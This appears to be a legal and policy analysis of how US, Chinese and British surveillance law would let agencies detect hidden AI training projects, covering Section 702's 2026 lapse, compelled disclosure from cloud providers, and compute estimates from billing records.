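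On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority to pass it. DeCamp (2026), in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, reports that seven Democrats supported the bill and 19 Republicans opposed it. One of those Republicans, Thomas Massie, wanted a warrant requirement for searches concerning US citizens. Section 702 lapsed the next day, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA.

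Collection still continues because, under the 2008 law that created Section 702, any "order, authorization, or directive" already in effect stays in effect until its own expiry date. In March 2026, the FISA Court approved another year of collection, according to lawmakers and congressional aides. That year runs until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

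Some commentators expected companies to resist directives issued under a law no longer in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) gives good reasons to think they would lose. Companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can still hold those that refuse in contempt. The court also has a precedent from 2008, when a company disputed a directive after the temporary law of 2007 had expired and the court ruled that such directives remained binding.

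These transition rules preserve existing approvals but do not clearly allow the court to approve a new subject. An agency that wanted an AI certification would probably have to wait for Congress to restore Section 702. Until March, the agency can presumably keep adding foreign targets under the existing certifications.

By early December 2026 Congress had still not restored Section 702. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew it before the new Congress sits in January. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) quotes Himes telling The Hill that it would otherwise be "a very different 702". The Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of civil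 liberties groups asked congressional leaders not to do this. On 8 December, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bombshell* (2026), negotiators were about to release the bill's final text, so it was still uncertain whether the bill would include the renewal.

Of the bills before Congress, H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, while S. 3893 would require warrants for searches using Americans' identifiers and narrow the range of companies that have to assist. Neither the extension nor the warrant rule would bring private AI projects within the certifications.

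### What happens without Section 702

If Congress does nothing by 17 March, an agency that needs an American company's help to intercept a foreigner's messages will generally have to get a Title I order for each target. Section 702 had about 580 times as many targets in 2025 as Title I and the other probable-cause provisions combined. Neither the agencies nor the court could process individual applications for more than a small fraction of the Section 702 targets.

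A search for small AI projects would probably involve few enough targets that the agency could apply for each one individually. The harder obstacle is the requirement that the target be a foreign power or work for one. Suppose the agency has excellent evidence that the start-up is twelve private individuals using private money to train a model far above a treaty limit. That evidence would give the court no reason to think the company meets the requirement, and better evidence of the same kind would only confirm that it is private.

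Congress has widened Title I before. In 2004 it allowed surveillance of foreign terrorists acting alone, under a provision that expired in 2020, and in 2008 it added people and groups that spread weapons of mass destruction. Congress could also add groups that develop prohibited AI. That would require a separate change from the one Congress made for drugs in 2024, which altered only the kind of information agencies may seek.

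Six days before the lapse, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley wrote to Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, urging that agencies list the targets they might lose, find other ways to collect on them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. An order could direct more effort to collecting from cables and computers abroad. It probably could not replace directives to companies, because Congress has made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the United States.

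### The dispute over searching Americans' messages

When a foreign target writes to someone in the United States, the agency gets both sides of the conversation. Analysts can later search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The debate over renewing the law is mainly about these searches, and much less about whether agencies should collect foreigners' messages at all.

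The FBI's searches attract the most criticism because the FBI investigates domestic crime. The number of these searches has fallen steeply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the volunteers of the privacy site anoni.net, gives the 2022 figure, and the later figures come from ODNI.

| Period | US-person terms the FBI used in searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
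| December 2022 to November 2023 | 57,094 |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 5,518 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 7,413 |

These are counts of distinct search terms, and one American may have several. They also include some foreigners' terms, because the FBI can run many searches as a batch and counts the whole batch if even one term belongs to a US person. The FBI can search only the data from about 3% of Section 702 targets, which would be some 10,600 people or groups in 2025. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center reported another 7,724 US-person terms that year for searches that included the content of messages.

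Supporters of the present rules argue that a search collects nothing new, since the government already holds the messages lawfully. A search can also identify an American company as the victim of a foreign hacker or rule out an innocent person with the same name as a suspect. The government says more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702, and in November the Attorney General and two intelligence chiefs warned that delay in restoring it would endanger lives. But both claims concern the collection as a whole, which would continue even if searches required a warrant.

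The more important objection to requiring warrants is a practical one, that analysts often search for an American's name before there is probable cause of anything, sometimes to protect that American. The FBI estimates that 786 of its search terms in 2025 were mainly for protection, though it only began recording this in January of that year. A warrant law could exempt these searches. Critics worry most about cases in which the American was the target or subject of an FBI investigation, of which there were 3,934.

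Critics answer that the government would need a warrant to read these Americans' messages if it targeted them directly, and that targeting a foreigner instead shouldn't remove that requirement. They cite past abuse and don't trust the FBI to approve its own searches. In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer for each US-person search, and it banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. Supporters can point to the 94% fall in these searches since 2022 as a sign that internal controls work. But the fall also weakens their argument that a warrant requirement would be unmanageable, because the court would now have to consider a few thousand requests instead of more than a hundred thousand.

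In February 2025 a federal district court agreed with the critics, holding in the criminal case *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the government must get a warrant for each search with a US-person term unless an established exception applies. No court had reached that conclusion before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case went to the appeals court in New York.

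The FISA Court's ruling of March 2026 might clarify what the government may currently do, but the public can't read it. In April, Senators Cotton and Warner asked the government to finish its declassification review and publish the ruling within 15 days. The American Prospect (2026) noted in May that the government has 180 days to publish any opinion that significantly interprets the law, a period that would have ended in mid-September. The anoni.net summary still described the order as unpublished on 4 December. The court allowed collection for another year, but its reasons and any new conditions are secret.

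A warrant requirement would make little difference to a search for the start-up or the Chinese group, because their members are foreigners. It would matter if either had an American contact. An analyst who finds that person's name in a foreign researcher's messages can currently search for it if the search is reasonably likely to produce foreign intelligence. Under a warrant requirement, the analyst would need a judge's approval, probably while knowing only that the two had corresponded.

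### The four projects under these laws

| Project | Section 702 | Title I | Executive Order 12333 | Criminal warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Eligible people, but no certification clearly fits | Not without a link to a foreign power | Yes, for collection abroad | Only for a US crime |
| Chinese group | As for the start-up, and US companies hold little of its data | Not without a link to a foreign power | Yes | Only for a US crime, with few records in reach |
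| Five Americans | No | Not without a link to a foreign power | No, for a domestic project | Only for a US crime |
| State laboratory | Yes, where staff use US services | Yes, for surveillance inside the US | Yes | Only for a US crime, with few records in reach |

The state laboratory is the easiest case legally. Its government is a foreign power, an existing certification covers information about its work, and an agency can also spy on it abroad without court approval. The law would allow an agency to copy the laboratory's files, though the air gap might prevent it.

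The agency has an incentive to find a government connection to the start-up, because without one it would have to rely on collection abroad, even though American companies hold the most useful records. If a state investment fund owns most of the company and directs its research, the company may be a "related entity" under the foreign governments certification and perhaps a foreign power under Title I. A small state grant or a founder who used to work for a ministry should not be enough. If a member of the start-up travels to a conference in San Francisco, the agency must stop Section 702 collection on that person during the visit.

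The Chinese group has no state backing, but the agency might not know this at first and could reasonably investigate whether it had any. Section 702 would cover only what the members do through American companies, such as using an old email account or a code repository. Nearly all other collection would have to rely on Executive Order 12333, which permits the agency to collect but doesn't give it access to Chinese networks.

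The five Americans are the hardest to reach. They are US persons inside the United States, so an agency can't target them under Section 702. The statute also forbids targeting a foreign friend in order to read the Americans' messages. If one of them wrote to a foreigner whom the NSA was already targeting, the NSA would collect the message, but the group has little reason to discuss the project with anyone abroad. Title I would become available if they were secretly working for a foreign government, so they have stronger legal protection if they are acting on their own convictions.

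That leaves a criminal investigation. Training a model on one's own servers is not in itself a crime, but investigators could still find that the group broke the law in obtaining its money, hardware or data. If it had stolen a company's model, for instance, a judge could authorise a search of the servers. Without such a crime, officials would have to rely on public information, what neighbours and suppliers choose to tell them, and data they can buy. The groups that oppose a quick renewal of Section 702 also want to restrict those purchases.

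A US law against unmonitored clusters, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, would create the crime that investigators now lack as a basis for a search warrant. They would still need probable cause to search the particular commercial unit. A flat electricity load would probably not be enough by itself, but it might be when combined with an electrician's description of eight AI servers.

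## What Chinese and British law let agencies collect

American law strongly protects a private AI project that has no foreign government behind it and commits no crime. Chinese and British law protect it much less, because agencies in both countries can act on a threat to national security alone. A British agency usually needs a judge's approval first, while a Chinese agency needs only approval from within the government.

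### China's National Intelligence Law

The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) was the first law China published about its intelligence agencies. It applies to the civilian state security agencies, military intelligence and the intelligence branches of the police.

Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. It does not specify what a company must do. Article 14 is more practical because it lets an agency require organisations and citizens to give "necessary" help. An agency could use it to demand one customer's files from a cloud company.

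Officers can also collect information themselves. With the required documents, they may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files (Article 16). They may commandeer buildings and communications equipment and install devices there, though they must later restore the premises and pay compensation (Article 17). At a data centre, they could copy the usage logs and leave a monitoring device on the network. Article 15 permits "technical reconnaissance", which in Chinese law generally means covert measures such as wiretapping, after "strict approval procedures". The article gives courts no role in those procedures and does not specify which official decides.

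Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work faces a warning, dismissal or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. The penalties for leaking secrets about the work are similar. Officers must not exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. People may report abuses to the "relevant authorities", which must investigate and reply, but the law doesn't provide for a hearing before a judge or require an agency to tell people that it has watched them.

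### What companies in China must keep and hand over

China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016, last amended in 2025, requires companies that run networks to verify users' real identities before giving them internet access or messaging accounts, and to keep network logs for at least six months. This ensures that investigators have records to request. The companies must also give technical help to the police and state security agencies in criminal and national security cases. The 2025 amendment added an article that supports AI research and calls for closer monitoring of its risks, but it did not prohibit private research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the amended text.

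The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) covers stored data more directly. Police and state security agencies that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must get internal approval, and the company that holds the data must then cooperate. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese government's permission.

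China's Counter-Espionage Law makes it dangerous to help foreign spies, who would collect data without legal permission. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) gives the revised definition of espionage, which includes stealing, buying or illegally providing any document or data related to national security. The earlier definition covered only state secrets and intelligence, according to the US government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC, 2023). An engineer at a Chinese cloud company who sold an AI project's usage logs to a foreign agency could therefore be guilty of espionage even if nobody had classified the logs as secret.

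### The dispute over what the intelligence law changed

Within a month of the law's passage, Tanner (2017) set out the broad reading in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Tanner argued that the drafters were shifting citizens' duties from defending against foreign spies towards helping China to spy, and that the vague wording put foreigners' Chinese colleagues at particular risk. Others have gone further. The Jamestown Foundation (2024) reads Article 7 as forbidding companies to withhold data from intelligence agencies. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) describes a duty on "all Chinese everywhere".

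Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to make anyone gather or share information. The article has no penalty of its own, and the law punishes a failure to cooperate only where it amounts to obstructing intelligence work. The law does not define "intelligence", but Article 11 describes the information that agencies should collect as concerning conduct that endangers China's security and involves foreigners.

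This seems right about Article 7 but less convincing about the law as a whole. Article 2 gives intelligence work wider purposes, including informing major government decisions and protecting economic development. An agency that wants a customer's files can also use Article 14 and might well treat a refusal as obstruction. Daum accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, with or without this law.

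Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, finds the text even less reassuring. The telecoms manufacturer Huawei had relied on an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law did not oblige it to build backdoors (hidden ways into its equipment). Clarke replied that China could force Huawei to build one anyway, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. Daum and Clarke agree that the state's power over companies doesn't come from the 2017 law.

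The legal history supports them. According to China Justice Observer's summary, the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law already required organisations to provide evidence in espionage investigations and did not let them refuse. The Canadian security service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* likewise describes the 2017 law as largely writing down existing practice. The broad reading probably exaggerates how much changed in 2017, though it may still describe fairly well what a company can expect.

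It is less clear what companies have done in practice. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has let users report content directly to the cyber police, and its Communist Party secretary wanted similar arrangements with most other agencies, according to the Jamestown Foundation. But the ride-hailing company Didi at first refused to give data to police investigating the murder of passengers, and Tencent and Alibaba declined to supply their transaction data to a credit-reporting programme under the central bank. So Chinese companies sometimes resist the state, at least over commercially valuable data or in a dispute that becomes public. However, none of these refusals involved an intelligence agency, and a company that refused such an agency would have to keep the request secret.

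In 2019 the Financial Times asked lawyers whether Huawei could refuse. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said it could not. Others thought it would have particular difficulty withholding data stored in China, which is the case that matters most for an AI project on a Chinese cloud. *TikTok* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, stresses that the government has legal and "extra-legal" means of making companies based in China comply. An agency planning a search should assume that Beijing can get any record a company keeps in mainland China, whichever reading of Article 7 is correct.

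The readings differ more on whether the law applies abroad. Zhong Lun's opinion held that the law does not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries or to its employees outside China. Huawei also cited a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* found that the review explicitly states that it is not an opinion on Chinese law. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded from a literal reading that the law could cover foreign subsidiaries. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, adds that several related Chinese laws apply beyond China's borders. This question may matter less than who controls the computers. If staff in China can log in to a subsidiary's servers in Frankfurt, an agency can pressure those staff without settling whether the law applies in Germany.

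### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

Britain regulates interception, government hacking and demands for communications data under one statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the Act's main safeguard, the "double lock". An intelligence agency's warrant must be approved by both a Secretary of State (a senior minister) and a Judicial Commissioner (a current or former senior judge). Both must consider whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate.

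An agency can get a warrant on national security grounds alone, without showing that the target committed a crime or works for a foreign power. British citizens have no special status. If the five Americans were Britons in Bristol, an agency could get a warrant to read their messages or hack their servers, provided the minister and the commissioner agreed that the project was dangerous enough.

The Act also permits bulk collection, which means gathering communications without first choosing a target. A bulk interception warrant might cover the traffic on an undersea cable. Its main purpose must be to obtain communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive, or the metadata of those communications. Analysts may examine the material only for "operational purposes" listed in the warrant, which must be more specific than national security in general. They need a separate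 warrant to select the content of messages by someone known to be in the British Islands.

Bulk equipment interference applies the same approach to hacking. An agency might hack many devices on a foreign network because it knows that one of them belongs to a hidden project but doesn't know which one. The hacking needs the same double approval, and its main purpose must again be to collect information from abroad.

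Unlike Section 702, these powers let an agency collect first and look for an unknown project afterwards. The existing operational purposes may not cover AI, but ministers can approve a new one without new legislation. The agency would still have to persuade a commissioner that sifting through many innocent people's traffic was proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights also requires countries that intercept in bulk to set clear rules on matters such as how analysts select material and who supervises them.

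Britain can also order companies to prepare for future warrants. The Act provides for three kinds of notice, all of which need the double lock:

- A data retention notice makes a company keep specified metadata.
- A technical capability notice makes it maintain the technical means to comply with warrants.
- A national security notice makes it take other steps that the minister considers necessary.

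A notice gives an agency no data by itself. The agency still needs a warrant or other authorisation for each collection.

### What changed in 2024

The most useful change for finding an unknown project is in how agencies can search internet connection records, which show the online services a device has connected to. Agencies could already ask who had used a particular service at a known time. They can now ask which people or devices used one or more services during a specified period. The Home Office gives the example of devices that connect to banking apps and to servers controlling malware at the same time.

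An agency could look for AI developers in a similar way, for instance by asking which customers connected to a model-hosting site, a dataset archive and a chip supplier in the same fortnight. Most of the matches would probably be students and ordinary software companies. The Home Office warns that these queries are "highly susceptible to imprecise construction", and agencies need separate authorisation to investigate anyone the query identifies. The records come from internet providers, so the method is mainly useful for finding projects in Britain. In national security cases, a senior officer in the agency can approve the query without a judge.

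Parliament also relaxed the rules on bulk personal datasets, which hold information about many people, most of them of no interest to the agencies. Datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, such as news articles, now need a lighter authorisation. The names on AI papers and conference programmes would probably qualify. Agencies can also use a double-locked warrant to examine a dataset that stays on a company's own systems. A chip reseller's customer database might be worth examining this way if the reseller gave them access.

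The new rules on notices mainly affect multinational companies. The Home Office wanted to make clear that the Act covers every part of a company that serves people in Britain, including parts based abroad. The government could already enforce some technical capability notices against foreign companies, and it can now enforce data retention notices against them too. A company that contests a notice need not comply during the review, but the UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) bars it from making changes in the meantime that would reduce agencies' existing access. The Home Secretary can also require selected companies to give advance warning of such changes.

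### The three countries compared

| | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | FISA Court approves the rules for Section 702 and each target under Title I; no court approves targets under Executive Order 12333 | Officials approve covert measures internally | Minister and Judicial Commissioner approve warrants and notices; a senior officer can approve some metadata requests |
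| Reach abroad | Orders to companies under US jurisdiction; the agencies' own collection overseas | Intelligence work "at home and abroad"; power over foreign subsidiaries disputed | Orders to companies serving people in Britain, though harder to enforce abroad; the agencies' own collection overseas |
| Secrecy | Orders are secret, but ODNI publishes yearly totals | Companies must keep intelligence work secret; the intelligence law requires no public statistics | Companies must keep notices secret unless the minister permits disclosure; a commissioner oversees the agencies |
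| Appeal | Companies can challenge directives in the FISA Court | Complaint to the relevant authorities | Companies can seek a review; companies and individuals can go to a special tribunal |

For a foreigner abroad, the American and Chinese systems are more alike than they appear in the table. American agencies can tap a foreign cable under Executive Order 12333 without a judge approving the target, and Chinese agencies do not need a judge's approval either. Britain is stricter than both in this respect, since it requires a Judicial Commissioner to approve bulk interception of foreigners' messages.

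Britain's tribunal has recently shown some independence over secrecy. In a case about a technical capability notice to Apple, the government argued that even confirming the notice existed would damage national security. The judges heard the argument in three parts (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The first was open to the public. Apple could attend the second, but the civil liberties groups bringing a parallel claim could not. The third excluded Apple as well, so a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the absent parties. The judges rejected the government's position and confirmed that the notice existed (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They have not yet decided whether it was lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

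Few small AI projects would benefit from such an appeal. The company that receives an order can hire lawyers to contest it, but its customer usually doesn't know the order exists. A provider with thousands of customers has little reason to appeal on behalf of one that rents 64 chips.

### The four projects under Chinese and British law

**The start-up.** British law allows more collection against the start-up than Section 702 does, because it doesn't require a certification that covers AI. Messages between the start-up's country and the United States count as overseas communications, so Britain may intercept them in bulk if they pass through cables it can tap. The start-up's US cloud company very probably serves British customers too, which would bring it within the Act. But the company also has to obey American law on disclosing data, so a British warrant might not be enough. Chinese agencies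 have no comparable power over that company and would probably have to hack into its systems. If the start-up rented from the foreign branch of a Chinese cloud company instead, the dispute over how far China's intelligence law reaches would matter.

Chinese authorities can identify the Chinese group's members from their registered accounts, order the cloud company to produce its logs and send officers to search the group's office. Daum's reading of Article 11 wouldn't protect them, because even if a purely domestic group falls outside foreign-related intelligence work, the police and state security agencies can use the Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law instead.

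Foreign agencies, by contrast, have no practical way to enforce an order against the Chinese cloud company, even if the group's chips are in Hong Kong. A British notice might apply on paper if the company has customers in Britain, but China restricts what the company may hand over. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China researchers, reports that in April 2026 China also introduced measures against foreign jurisdiction it considers improper. Some rules about data in China may not apply to data in Hong Kong, because CSET's translator notes that it counts as outside the People's Republic for the purposes of the Cybersecurity Law.

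Chinese law permits intelligence work against the five Americans, and British law gives Americans no special protection, but agencies in either country would have little to collect because the group uses no cloud, encrypts its messages and sends little abroad. A Chinese company would hold useful records only if the group had sent requests to its model, which the group could avoid by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Executive Order 12333 forbids American agencies to ask Britain for any spying on the group that they may not do themselves.

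British agencies could seek warrants to intercept the communications of the state laboratory's staff or to hack its suppliers, and Chinese agencies could attempt the same with internal approval. Neither country's law can force the laboratory's government to give access to the building. If that government is China's, the laws that would expose the Chinese group to collection protect the laboratory, because officials can keep its records secret and prosecute anyone who passes them to a foreign agency.

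### A project that neither side can command

Suppose the start-up replaces its US cloud, email and code hosting providers with local ones. It may create just as many records as before, but neither the US nor the Chinese government can order anyone to hand them over.

Such arrangements may become more common as governments try to keep data out of foreign hands. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes governments that require companies to store personal data on local servers and also require those companies to be local, which Chander calls "data localization squared". The aim is immunity from foreign jurisdiction, and a hidden project would benefit from that immunity even if its government didn't know the project existed.

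The obvious first step for a foreign agency is to ask the host government for help. The host's police may be able to demand the cloud company's logs within days if local law gives them grounds, but it may not if training the model is legal there. The request also reveals what the agency suspects, and a government that learns of a promising AI project may prefer to protect it or take it over.

If the host country refuses, or the agency doesn't trust it, the agency can intercept messages as they leave the country, recruit someone at the cloud company or break into the company's network. The US, China and Britain can each legally authorise their agencies to do this, but the host country can still prosecute anyone it catches.

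The agency should also check whether the project is as local as it looks. The start-up's members may still use old American email accounts, or its new cloud company may keep backups with a foreign one. Even one such connection could let the American or Chinese government order a company to hand over data. That data probably wouldn't include the training code, but it might identify the people involved.

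For Beijing, the five Americans are in much the same position, because Chinese orders do not bind the companies they deal with. China could report them to Washington, but US investigators would still need evidence of a crime.

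## Getting data from cloud and AI companies

Compelled disclosure is better suited to the start-up than to any of the other projects, because American companies run its chips, host its email and code, and supply its AI assistant. Together, their records could describe nearly all of its work. To use these records, an agency has to find the right company, choose and serve a legal order that fits the case, and interpret what it receives. For example, the agency might begin with only the work email address of one of the start-up's twelve members.

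### Finding the company

Public internet records show which firm handles the mail for any domain, so the agency can identify the start-up's email host in seconds. Identifying its cloud company takes longer. The cloud company's invoices are probably in the members' email, if the agency can lawfully read it, and the start-up's bank has records of the monthly payments. If the agency has seen a member log in to a remote machine, it can look up that machine's IP address (its number on the internet) in a public registry of address owners.

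The start-up may rent its chips through several companies. A reseller might send the bill while a cloud company operates the servers in a building that someone else owns. The building's owner may know only which cloud company rents the space. An agency that approaches the wrong company loses time and risks alerting the start-up.

### Choosing the order

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs most demands for data that American companies hold for their customers. It requires stronger grounds for more revealing data. National security letters and Section 702 directives are separate powers for intelligence work.

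| Instrument | Who approves it | What the government needs | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or grand jury | Relevance to an investigation | Name, address, means of payment, login times and network addresses |
| Stored Communications Act order | A judge | Specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Other account records, such as detailed usage logs |
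| Stored Communications Act warrant | A judge | Probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime | Stored files and messages |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying | Basic subscriber and billing records |
| Section 702 directive | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence, under rules the FISA Court approves | A foreign target abroad and an approved subject | Messages, stored files and account records |

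Investigators mostly use the first three in criminal cases. These are of no use against the start-up unless investigators can point to an offence, such as a breach of export controls.

A national security letter looks more promising because it needs no judge. *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (Hurwitz, 2022) describes it as an administrative subpoena for subscriber information. The appeals court in that case upheld an order requiring a company to keep three of these letters secret until the government told it otherwise. But the letters are for investigations of terrorism or spying, and a private group that trains a model is engaged in neither. The FBI might use one to investigate someone who secretly buys chips for the state laboratory.

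Section 702 directives can be used to target foreigners abroad, such as the start-up's members, without requiring a crime. However, no certification clearly covers private AI projects, and the law has lapsed, though existing directives continue. The government serves a company with a directive once, then sends it selectors, such as email addresses, as new targets come up. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022) quotes a directive that required a company to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" while protecting the secrecy of the collection. If the start-up's email host already has a directive, the agency may only have to send it one more address. It is less clear whether the government could serve a new company during the lapse.

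The location of the servers usually doesn't matter, so the start-up gains little by choosing its American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt. Microsoft once refused to give American prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland, and Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. The Act requires a company under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls wherever the data is stored, although the company can sometimes object that doing so would break another country's law.

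The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign investigators send orders straight to American companies. Britain's agreement does not let it target Americans and covers serious crime, so British investigators would also need a serious offence to investigate before they could get the start-up's files this way.

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that serve the public from giving customers' data to the government without an order, but they may volunteer it in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, or to protect their own rights or property. The second exception could matter more for AI projects, because a customer who breaks the terms of service may give the company grounds to investigate and report even where an agency has no grounds for an order.

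### Who has to assist with Section 702

Only an "electronic communication service provider", as the statute defines it, has to obey a directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original definition included telephone companies, services that let users send messages, remote computing services, other communication providers with access to messages, and the staff of all these companies. A remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public over a network, so a company that rents chips to anyone who can pay has been covered since 2008.

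In 2022 a company whose name remains secret asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to set aside part of a directive. The company accepted that some of its services made it a covered provider but argued that one kind did not. The court considered that kind of service separately and ruled for the company, because the service did not itself let users send or receive communications. The judge cited earlier decisions that a mobile phone doesn't provide a communication service just because people communicate with it. A higher court upheld the decision in 2023. *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), from the American law firm ZwillGen, notes that the ruling covered only portions of the company's service.

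The New York Times reported that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing. According to a letter from the Brennan Center (2024) and other civil liberties groups, Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, described it similarly on the Senate floor. Public cloud processing was already covered, so the company probably housed or connected other firms' machines rather than renting processing to the public itself. The government never argued in the case that the service was remote computing, which supports this reading.

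Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to carry or store communications. It also added "custodians" to the list of people who must help. It excluded dwellings, community facilities, food service establishments, and public accommodations such as hotels.

Critics objected that this covered nearly everybody else. *RISAA's Surveillance Expansion*, a Brennan Center fact sheet, argues that most businesses provide some service and all have a telephone or a Wi-Fi router. It adds that a business unable to separate a target's messages from everyone else's might have to give the NSA access to all of them. The fact sheet quotes Marc Zwillinger, who advised the court in the case that led to the change. Zwillinger said officials chose broad language because they would not name the type of company they wanted to cover.

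Officials promised to use the new wording narrowly. In the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee explains that Congress meant it only for the type of service in the court case. The government had an "extremely small" number of companies in mind. The Justice Department agreed to give Congress a classified list of them and a report every six months. But as the Brennan Center points out in its letter, the promise does not bind later administrations.

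The committee then tried to put the promise into law, but Congress didn't enact the change. The committee voted 17 to 0 for a narrower definition in its 2024 intelligence bill, according to The Record's *Senate Intel Committee approves changes narrowing scope of Section 702 surveillance law*. The text, which the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth published, would have limited the new directives to the type of service addressed in the two secret rulings and let the FISA Court review each directive. Senator Ron Wyden welcomed the narrowing but objected to "secret law". Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, replied that publishing the details would help adversaries.

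Several proposals followed in 2026. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Wyden and three colleagues, would repeal the wider definition. *Lee, Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Protections Against Warrantless Data Searches*, from Senator Lee's office, describes another bill that would correct a definition the senators call "overbroad." In the House, Andy Biggs's *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the change an expiry date.

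None of these had become law when Section 702 lapsed. A defender of Section 702 writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) dismisses the two Senate bills as repackaged proposals that Congress has already rejected. That may be true of the bills as a whole, but the committee's unanimous vote shows that many supporters of Section 702 also thought this definition went too far.

### Landlords, colocation sites and repair contractors

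A project that owns its machines may still keep them in someone else's building. Suppose the start-up buys its 64 chips and puts them in a colocation site in Virginia. Colocation sites are data centres that rent space, power and network connections to customers with their own servers. The start-up no longer uses a cloud company, but the site's operator has physical access to its equipment.

ZwillGen's *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024) interprets the new wording as covering data centres and commercial landlords, and possibly cleaners, delivery staff and utility companies. On that reading, the colocation site and a contractor who comes to replace a failed chip are both covered providers. Under the narrower official promise, if the secret case did concern data centres, the colocation site is probably covered, but an ordinary landlord or repair contractor probably isn't.

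A landlord who also supplies the internet connection may have been covered even before 2024. The FISA Court discussed a case in which a federal court had treated a cruise line as a provider of electronic communication services because it gave passengers Wi-Fi.

These hosts can't produce much by themselves. The colocation operator knows who pays, who visits and how much power the servers draw, and it could let an agency copy the traffic on the network cable, but it has no password for the servers. If the start-up encrypts its disks and connections, the agency gets only metadata and what it can observe of the hardware.

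None of this helps against the five Americans. The agency still isn't allowed to target them, so it can't serve a directive on their landlord to learn what they are doing. The wider definition matters most for a foreign group that keeps its own machines in the United States, which would be unusual for a group trying to hide from American agencies.

### Reading what comes back

If the agency has a valid order, the start-up's cloud company can probably produce five kinds of record:

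- identity: the name, email address and phone number on the account, which may be false
- payment: card or bank details, usually harder to fake because a bank has checked them
- chip-hours: how many chips of which type the customer rented, and when
- logs: logins, network addresses, and the starting and stopping of machines
- stored files: code, data, saved copies of the model and backups, if they still exist

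The chip-hours allow a rough estimate of how much computing the start-up did. A bill for 64 chips over 30 days means at most about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, if the chips ran at full 16-bit speed. Even at a tenth of that speed, the total would exceed the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring a training run. But the bill doesn't show whether the start-up used the chips to train a model. It could have used them to answer customers' questions or simulate proteins.

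The stored files could settle this, but they are the easiest records to lose. Cloud companies normally erase a rented machine's local disks when the customer gives the machine up, so training code kept only on those disks is lost. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government can require a company to preserve existing records for 90 days while it applies for an order, and can renew the request once, but it has to ask before the customer deletes the files or gives up the machine.

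Encryption can further limit the readable data a cloud company can provide. If the company encrypts a customer's files with keys it holds, it can decrypt the files and hand them over. Many companies also let customers manage their own keys inside the company's system, but the company may still be technically able to use those keys. If the customer encrypts files before uploading them, or holds the keys on separate equipment, the company can't read the files.

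The order still produces some data in that case. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, from anoni.net, describes a grand jury subpoena to the messaging service Signal in October 2026. Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. A cloud company would have far more data, because it has to bill for the chips.

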